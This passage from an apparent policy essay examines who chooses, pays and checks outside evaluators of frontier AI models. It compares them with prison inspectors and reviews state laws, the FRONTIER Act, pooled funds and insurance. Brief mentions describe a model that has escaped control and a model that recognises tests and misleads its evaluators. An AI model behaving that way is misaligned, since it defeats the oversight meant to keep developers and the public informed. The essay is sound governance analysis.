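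## Who oversees AI evaluators, and how does that differ from prisons?

An evaluator that has little to lose from softening a report will be careful mainly if somebody checks its work. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office sometimes checks the work of prison inspectors. No equivalent body checks AI evaluators in the United States yet. Few laws mention these evaluators, and most of the laws that mention them regulate only the developer.

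### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe in the framework how they use outside evaluators to assess those risks, and state in the report accompanying each new model what part those evaluators played. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft of the bill required independent audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

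New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on disclosure. Under both laws, a developer that wants an outside evaluation chooses the evaluator, arranges the payment and receives the full report. Both states can fine a developer for breaking the rules, but neither law creates a body that can discipline the evaluator.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulation that centres on published safety frameworks like these. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duty falls on the developer, so the developer will presumably hire and pay the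 auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's original scheme.

Under a law passed in spring 2026, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five AI inspectors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), in a pilot lasting several years. Developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that an IVO's certificate would help a company defend itself in court, without shielding it completely. Prison operators also cite accreditation in their defence, but Connecticut's certificate would carry weight by law, which would make it more valuable to developers and to the IVOs selling it. The department would presumably control IVOs mainly through its power to approve them. California considered a stronger version, SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from injury lawsuits, but it failed this session.

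The European Union asks for outside testing more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks. They don't have to do this if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

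In Europe, the developer chooses the evaluator, and the code leaves the two to agree on payment. Any report the evaluator writes goes to the EU's AI Office along with the developer's own account of the risks, but the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can't disqualify a lenient evaluator. But the EU has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power to evaluate is probably the closest thing in European or American law to a second check by an evaluator the developer didn't choose.

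The latest American step is a set of voluntary pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House published the dates on December 3, so a company that hadn't already started looking had four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms the company already knows.

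### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress is considering several proposals that would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

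Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill still uses IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The details below come from the July text and may have changed in the revision. A new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

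The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by size. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

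King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a gap in these definitions. A company that has spent well over $10 billion but has no revenue yet would escape both the IVO and the annual audit, because both requirements depend on revenue.

Each very large developer chooses its own IVO. If the IVO finishes a report on March 1, it must send it at the same time to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer has until March 15 to describe what it will do about any faults, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether those plans are adequate. By March 31 the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The IVO repeats this process at least every six months. If new information overturns one of its earlier findings, it must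 report that within seven days.

Sending the report to the developer and the regulator at the same time guards against softened findings, because the developer can't edit the regulator's copy. Anthropic, by contrast, could edit METR's September summary before anyone else saw it. The bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer an early draft, but the IVO's lead assessor must sign a statement that the final report omits nothing material.

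The bill also bars developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, and bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other. Both rules appear only in the section on compliance audits. The section on IVOs leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write, which could add similar rules. But banning fees that depend on results would still leave evaluators with a reason to please developers, who could pay a flat fee and hire someone else next time. The July text does not limit how soon a developer may replace its IVO.

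The Under Secretary would have more power over evaluators than any official has now. An IVO would need a licence, and to get one it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods.

Under the most unusual ground for revocation, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. Prison accreditors face no such rule. The rule would give an IVO a reason to look hard and report what it finds, but perhaps also to report too much. An IVO could protect itself by attaching fifty recommendations to every report, and readers might then struggle to find the important ones.

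King also expects competition to help, because no developer would want an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. But a client who wanted a shallow inspection would also want speed and a low price. New York's emissions-testing garages became more lenient when they had more rivals. King's stronger argument is that an IVO could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Gujarat's auditors could lose theirs too, but this had little effect until somebody repeated their measurements.

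All of this would take time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary licensed a suitable IVO on the day the rules were due, developers would have until late December 2028.

### Fines in place of a purchaser

The table compares the main kinds of oversight. Most act on the operator or the developer, and only the fourth row covers checks on the inspector.

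| | Contracted prisons | Frontier AI in the United States now | July FRONTIER text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchaser | Can deduct money or end the contract | None for most sales | None, but officials can seek fines or suspend a model |
| Written standards | Detailed, with some serious gaps | Mostly the developer's own framework | Minimum rules for frameworks and assessments |
| On-site inspection | Routine, and sometimes unannounced | By agreement with the developer | Legal right of access on request |
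| Checks on inspectors | Inspectors general, GAO and state auditors | No settled body | Repeat assessments and a yearly GAO report |
| Lawsuits | Mainly against the operator | Few tested cases | Broad immunity for IVOs |
| Complaints from inside | Prisoners, detainees and staff | Employees | Employees, with no new protection in the audit rules |

Tennessee could charge CoreCivic for understaffing because it was paying the company. Governments buy some AI services, but businesses and individuals buy most of them, so no single public customer can withhold payment when a developer falls short.

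The July text would use fines instead. For example, a very large developer that refused to give its IVO access to records or staff could owe up to $1 million for each day it refused. The smallest company in that class earns about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would take more than a fifth of its daily earnings. A company earning $100 billion a year, or $274 million a day, would lose less than half a percent.

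Who can impose a penalty may matter more than its size, as the reluctance of ICE's contract officials showed. The July text would let the US Attorney General or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports sue, so a state official who didn't depend on Washington could act when federal officials preferred not to. This improves on most prison contracts, which let only the purchaser make a deduction.

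A developer would not break the law by ignoring its IVO's recommendations. It would have to describe how it intends to respond, and if it planned to do very little, the IVO would tell the regulator that the response was inadequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and many serious faults would not meet that standard. The bill could easily produce findings that nobody has to act on, as ICE's inspections did.

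Publicity might make up for some of this, as it did with the English inspectorate's public letter about Birmingham prison. A developer's published report could do the same if enough remained after redaction to alarm people. But the English letter went to a minister who was responsible for the prison and had to reply in public. The July text puts no similar duty on the Secretary of Commerce after a bad report.

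An emergency order would be more flexible than ICE's two-failure rule, which cuts off funding for a whole facility, because the Secretary could restrict a single use of a model or one way of accessing it. An official reluctant to shut down a product that thousands of businesses rely on might still be willing to block one dangerous feature.

The MONITOR Act would give the government more leverage by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Delays would then cost developers money, just as empty beds cost prison companies money. The Act would also put more pressure on the IVO, because its report could delay a release worth a great deal to its client.

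### Standards that two assessors can read differently

ICE's standards required a yearly water test, so an inspector could ask for the certificate, and a second inspector could check whether the first had asked. The July text gives IVOs a much looser standard to apply. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

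Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible incident would do $100 billion of damage. One IVO puts the chance of that incident at 2%, for an expected damage of $2 billion, and passes the model. Another puts the chance at 8%, for an expected damage of $8 billion, and fails it. A year without an incident would be almost no evidence of which IVO was right, since both estimates make such a year at least 90% likely. A lenient IVO could therefore choose the lower figure with little risk of being proved wrong.

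This also weakens the rule on revoking licences. To revoke one because a model was not safe enough, the Under Secretary would have to show, with much the same guesswork, that the risk outweighed the benefits, so the rule would be easiest to apply after a disaster.

King thinks today's technical standards shouldn't be written into law, because they might soon be too strict, too weak or irrelevant. His concern is reasonable, since METR has already run short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, whereas a requirement to examine new prisoners makes as much sense now as in 1990. Detailed standards don't guarantee good inspection either, since the Bureau of Prisons' long checklist left out those examinations. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and could revise them more easily than Congress could a statute. Requiring IVOs to publish the estimates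 behind each verdict, for instance, would at least let others see where two of them disagreed.

The annual compliance audit has a different weakness, because it measures a developer against a framework the developer wrote. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing will pass more easily than one that promises to do it. No American prison operator in the earlier cases wrote the standards its inspectors applied. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit how vague a developer could be, but they mostly cover what a framework must discuss, not how safe the model must be.

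### Access without surprise visits

The July text improves most on current practice in legal access. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and OpenAI decides which of Transluce's extra requests to grant. An IVO could instead ask for any unredacted records it reasonably needed, and for access to staff and systems on the same basis. It would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. A developer that withheld records, as the operator of Camp East Montana did, could face a daily fine.

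The compliance auditors would have weaker access terms than IVOs. A developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking, and an auditor who can't keep notes may find it hard to defend a harsh conclusion. IVOs would face only reasonable security rules, written narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential information.

An IVO would get access on request, so the developer would usually know in advance what the IVO was going to examine. The bill has no equivalent of the unannounced visit, though an IVO with standing access to a company's logs could pick a past week at random to review. This would be harder to prepare for than a visit, provided the developer had kept complete logs.

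IVOs would assess a company continuously, like the monitors the Bureau of Prisons stationed in its contract prisons. Some of those monitors did little checking despite their access. An IVO could also grow too trusting, and the July text doesn't require developers to change IVOs after a set number of years. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, which would bring AI oversight closer to the English system of government controllers in private prisons. However, according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

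### Who would check the IVOs?

Inspectors general produced much of the best evidence about private prisons, because they could examine the companies' records and watch other inspectors at work. The July text would allow similar checks for AI. IVOs would have to keep the material behind each report for at least five years and show it to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. GAO would report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs were. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also examine how the Under Secretary licensed and supervised them.

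The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could become a proper back-check, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it or specify who would pay. It also doesn't require random selection. In Gujarat, random selection meant that any auditor's readings might be taken again. If six companies each received two reports a year, repeating a random fifth of them would mean two or three extra assessments annually, which a small office could arrange.

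It is less clear how much of an office there would be. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* finds that the bill does little to establish one. The July text lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. King says the new bill leaves out the $100 million a year that an earlier draft would have authorised for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Supervision of the IVOs would probably depend on yearly appropriations from Congress, which can close an office by not funding it, as it did with the detention ombudsman's.

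The Under Secretary may also have reasons to go easy on IVOs. If the office had licensed three, each serving two developers, revoking one licence would force two companies to find a new assessor immediately, and the remaining IVOs might not have enough staff to take them. ICE faced a similar problem when a failing grade would have left it short of beds. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so its leaders might not welcome a dispute that stalled a leading company's work. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after making certain findings, but an official who fears the consequences can delay those findings.

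### Immunity for the inspector

The Supreme Court denied private prison guards qualified immunity in *Richardson v. McKnight*, but the July text would make a licensed IVO immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

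If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the property's owners couldn't sue the IVO, even if it had approved a model it believed to be unsafe. The bill forbids IVOs from making material misrepresentations, but the fines it sets apply only to developers. The IVO could lose its licence, and prosecutors could presumably charge it under existing law with lying to a federal agency.

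There is a reasonable argument for some immunity, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator owns, and few organisations would take a job that might bankrupt them over an honest mistake. When Congress made credit rating agencies easier to sue, they kept their ratings out of official documents. But immunity for honest mistakes needn't also cover property losses from deliberate misconduct. Justice Breyer's reasoning in *Richardson* also counts against the clause, because he thought private companies competing for business needed immunity less than public officials did.

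The False Claims Act would seldom apply to IVOs, because developers would pay them. If the government paid instead, an IVO's own staff could sue it for charging for tests it never ran.

### Complaints and public records

Prisoners can report problems that inspectors miss, as prisoners in Idaho did about the empty guard posts. They have little power, but they experience the problems directly and have good reason to complain.

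The nearest equivalent at an AI company is an employee, who may see a fault early but depends on the company for a salary. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation when they report serious dangers. The July text would let anyone confidentially tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as a stolen model or one that had escaped control. Its sections on reporting and verification don't protect an employee who reports something less dramatic, such as a colleague steering the IVO away from a bad result. IVOs could interview a developer's staff, but the bill doesn't guarantee that the interviews would be private. After the dismissals at OpenAI, how much staff would say could depend on that privacy.

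Outsiders can also test a released model themselves. Developers that sign the EU's code agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. The July text has no similar right, so an American researcher who broke a model's safeguards would still depend on the developer's terms of use.

Journalists and advocacy groups would get a redacted report within 30 days, without having to ask or sue. Each redaction would need a stated justification, and the Under Secretary could review the redaction if a federal or state law officer objected.

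However, nobody outside government could ask for that review, and the July text would exempt everything the Under Secretary received about an assessment from the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists have used the Act to expose failures in prison monitoring, but if an AI developer blacked out too much and no official objected, they could not use it to challenge the redactions, either by filing a request or by going to court.

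## Which ways of choosing and paying evaluators does the evidence favour?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let each developer keep choosing and paying its own evaluator. Other proposals would have someone else do one or both. Brundage and colleagues considered payment by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy, but recommended none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

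The best evidence comes from Gujarat's pollution audits, where random assignment, adequate fees and back-checks worked in combination. Nobody has tested the other proposals against that combination, so they can only be judged by less direct comparisons.

### Licensed evaluators that developers choose

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that a government set a goal, license several private regulators that can achieve it, and require AI companies to hire one. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) The goal might be high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would decide which testing companies could provide that confidence, and a developer could hire any of those companies and switch later.

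Hadfield and Clark's best argument for private regulators is that a market could close the gap in investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for checking it, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire the engineers or take the financial risks needed to catch up. Officials would also supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

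Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, since each must meet the government's goal to keep its licence. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes, but biological attacks are too rare to judge a regulator by. If officials can't tell a thorough test from a shallow one, a lenient regulator may win more business, as lenient garages did in New York's emissions tests. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and warn that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market.

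*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer certified by a private regulator would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the government found the regulator negligent, it could revoke the regulator's licence, and all the regulator's clients would lose their protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

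However, once several companies had hired the same regulator, they would all have a reason to hope nobody discovered its mistakes. Officials might also hesitate to remove legal protection from several large companies at once. Anthropic (2026) opposes this kind of bargain, arguing that complying with federal rules shouldn't in itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and says it takes no corporate donations, wants the verifiers to compete and to lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. But Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and Fathom thinks checks for catastrophic risks should be mandatory.

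That concession fits the evidence. A company that volunteers for a check often wants people to believe the result, as Gujarat's cleaner plants seem to have done, but one that has to buy a check may just want a cheap pass. Competition among evaluators can reward either skill or leniency, depending on which the buyer wants.

### A pooled fund

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up something similar before a disaster.

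Under one proposal, each developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them between companies. An evaluator would then no longer risk losing a fee from a company by writing a harsh report about it.

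The developers as a group might still prefer mild reports, since a scandal at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. If contributions were voluntary, the fund's managers would have to worry about losing contributors over harsh reports, much as the American Correctional Association has to worry about losing prisons. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for the board overseeing American company auditors, would avoid this problem.

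Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but it could give developers influence over who counts as a qualified evaluator.

Anthropic supports some of these ideas. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, and for governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding and access. According to Fathom, Anthropic's plan includes pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

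### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator could assign evaluators without setting up a fund. The developer would still pay, but the fee would be fixed and the evaluator would not depend on the developer for its next job. Gujarat has used this arrangement for its factories since 2015.

The regulator might also prefer mild reports, especially if it promotes the AI industry or would have to act on bad news. Drawing names at random prevents favouritism among the evaluators on the list of qualified candidates, but the regulator could still keep strict evaluators off that list.

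Assigning evaluators at random is also harder for AI than for pollution. Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so they aren't interchangeable. If only two evaluators were qualified to review biological risks, each could expect to be assigned the same developer about every other year, and might not want to antagonise it.

It makes sense to assign evaluators to developers at random, but the evaluators should then be free to concentrate on whatever looks most dangerous. Gujarat's regulator similarly achieved more by visiting plants it suspected than by visiting plants at random.

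### Government evaluators

A government evaluator has no fee to lose, and a law could give it access whether or not the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a substantial team. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

But a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that slows them down. The closest warning is ICE. Its inspectors took no money from operators, but they passed nearly every facility while the agency needed more beds. The English prisons inspectorate is more encouraging, since it publishes harsh findings even though the government is short of cells.

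The American approach is weak on publication. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected to the government keeping its rules for testing AI private: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." A government could publish the standard for passing and old questions it no longer uses, though it would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

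Government evaluators may be most useful for checking private ones. A private evaluator might be lenient to please a client, and a government evaluator to help an industry. These motives can overlap, but a developer would find it harder to count on both evaluators being lenient than on just one.

### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay that criticised developer-chosen verifiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer has a reason to want an accurate assessment because it has to pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $2 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year, for an expected cost of $40 million a year. If an unnoticed fault makes the true chance 4%, the insurer is undercharging by $40 million a year, so it would be willing to pay $10 million for an inspection that found the fault.

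Nuclear power insurance is the closest precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts its prices according to what it finds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses this arrangement as a model for AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company but also reports less favourable evidence. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution.

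Insurers are reluctant to cover AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover. Trout wants to require policies of about $2 billion for specific catastrophic risks, but expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million by choice. The government would therefore have to push developers to form a jointly owned insurer, or force existing insurers to share the risk.

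An insurer can also have reasons to accept a shallow inspection. Trout warns that insurers competing for customers in a new market might charge and inspect too little. Large developers might insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which Trout would ban because it would put them back in charge of their own inspections. Since an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, a $100 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $2 billion one.

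Insurance is also more useful against shallow inspection than against softened public reports. An insurer wants accurate findings, but it has little reason to publish any that could frighten its client's customers or help people sue the client.

Mandatory insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without it, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. Ball's plan would remove much of that liability, so a government would struggle to combine his plan with mandatory insurance.

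Finally, insurers need data. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that early cyber insurers struggled because companies didn't have to report most attacks. Insurers have even less past data on catastrophic AI accidents. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers partly to give insurers information they can't get themselves. Insurers may therefore need good evaluators before they can price the risk well enough to encourage safety.

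### Evaluators who stay at the company

The best argument for resident evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, is Apollo's point that they can catch problems long before a model's release.

But residents may become afraid of losing their invitation, or too trusting of the people they work with, as some of the Bureau of Prisons' on-site monitors did.

Rotating the residents would help, but they need time to learn how a company works. If a new team needs three months, it spends a quarter of its time learning if it is replaced every year, but only about 6% if it is replaced every four years. A longer stay combined with occasional visits from a different evaluator would probably work better than frequent rotation. At Birmingham prison, the ministry acted only after an outside inspector visited.

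Residency determines what evaluators can see, but not who chooses or pays them. If a regulator assigned resident evaluators and a fund paid them, the developer couldn't remove them for writing a harsh report.

### Staff, secrets and money

The main shortage is of people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If six developers each needed a team of 15 and another five people for back-checks, they would need 120 people in total. The field could probably supply that many, but it couldn't also offer several independent teams for each specialty.

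Rules about conflicts of interest would further reduce the supply of evaluators. Many qualified people have worked for developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may own shares they can't sell yet. Ball suggests making evaluators' staff sell such investments, keeping recent industry employees off evaluators' boards and limiting the share of staff who come from industry. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer would also help, since someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. But if the rules are too strict, the remaining evaluators may be independent but not very skilled.

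Each extra team with access to a model is another way its secrets could leak. Back-checks add to this risk because two organisations see the same sensitive material. Both could work on the developer's premises, with only a few people allowed to read the most sensitive documents. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest isolated computer systems that let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it.

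Money is less of a problem. Under Koivula and Tlaie's levy, a developer that spends $40 billion a year on AI infrastructure would pay $20 million, or 50 cents of every $1,000.

### One year under a pooled fund

Suppose a law makes that $20 million levy compulsory. The fund draws an evaluator at random from those with the right skills and no financial ties to the developer. It pays the evaluator a flat $14 million, whatever the results. It spends another $4 million on back-checks and $2 million on secure workspace and administration.

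The evaluator runs 200 tests, which cost it $60,000 each, or $12 million in all. It sends the results to the fund, the developer and a public regulator at the same time. The fund waits until the results have been sent before picking 20 tests for a second evaluator to repeat on a stored copy of the same model.

If the first evaluator did ten tests carelessly, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. If it understated only one bad result, perhaps the most damaging one, the sample would include that test only 10% of the time. The fund should therefore always repeat the five tests where a bad result would harm the developer most, and draw the other 15 at random. This lowers the chance of including at least one of ten carelessly done routine tests to 56%.

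The second evaluator must also allow for luck. If a safeguard fails 12% of the time, an honest evaluator who makes 50 attempts to defeat it could easily succeed from two to ten times. With 500 attempts, the evaluator would usually succeed between 46 and 74 times, so a report of only 20 successes would look suspicious.

The evaluator also needs a financial reason to be careful. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to compare ways of paying private regulators. In the model, a developer can see how carefully its regulator works, and might behave safely only if the regulator is careful. The table illustrates this case for an evaluator that is paid $2 million and for which careful work costs $1 million more than careless work. It assumes somebody later discovers what the careless evaluator missed.

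| When the evaluator gets $2 million | Profit if careful | Profit if careless |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $1 million | $2 million |
| Only if it catches unsafe behaviour | −$1 million | $0 |
| Unless it missed something it should have caught | $1 million | $0 |

Paying evaluators only for the faults they find backfires, because a careful evaluator deters the developer from unsafe behaviour, then finds no faults and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the third rule.

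The fund could apply that rule by holding back $2 million of the $14 million fee until the back-checks are finished. Skimping on ten routine tests would save the evaluator $600,000 but carry a 56% chance of losing the $2 million, an expected loss of $1.12 million. The fee would still be flat in the most important sense, because a harsh report would earn the same as a mild one.

| Element | What it prevents | What it leaves |
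|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | A developer cutting off money after a harsh report | Fund managers who want to please the industry |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Evaluators who hope for a job at the developer |
| Flat fee that covers the work | Payment for a good result, and prices too low for proper testing | An evaluator who does as little as it can |
| Back-checks with money held back | Regular skimping, and softening of the most important results | A softened minor result, or a fault that both evaluators miss |
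| Simultaneous reports | The developer editing the regulator's copy | A regulator that ignores the report |

Even if every element works as intended, the developer still controls the records and systems that both evaluators see, so the law would need to give the evaluators a right of access. A model that recognises tests could also mislead both evaluators in the same way, and the back-check would then confirm the first evaluator's wrong answer.

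The design also puts no pressure on anyone to fix the faults. It would be easy to require a minister to reply in public, as one must after an urgent notification about an English prison.
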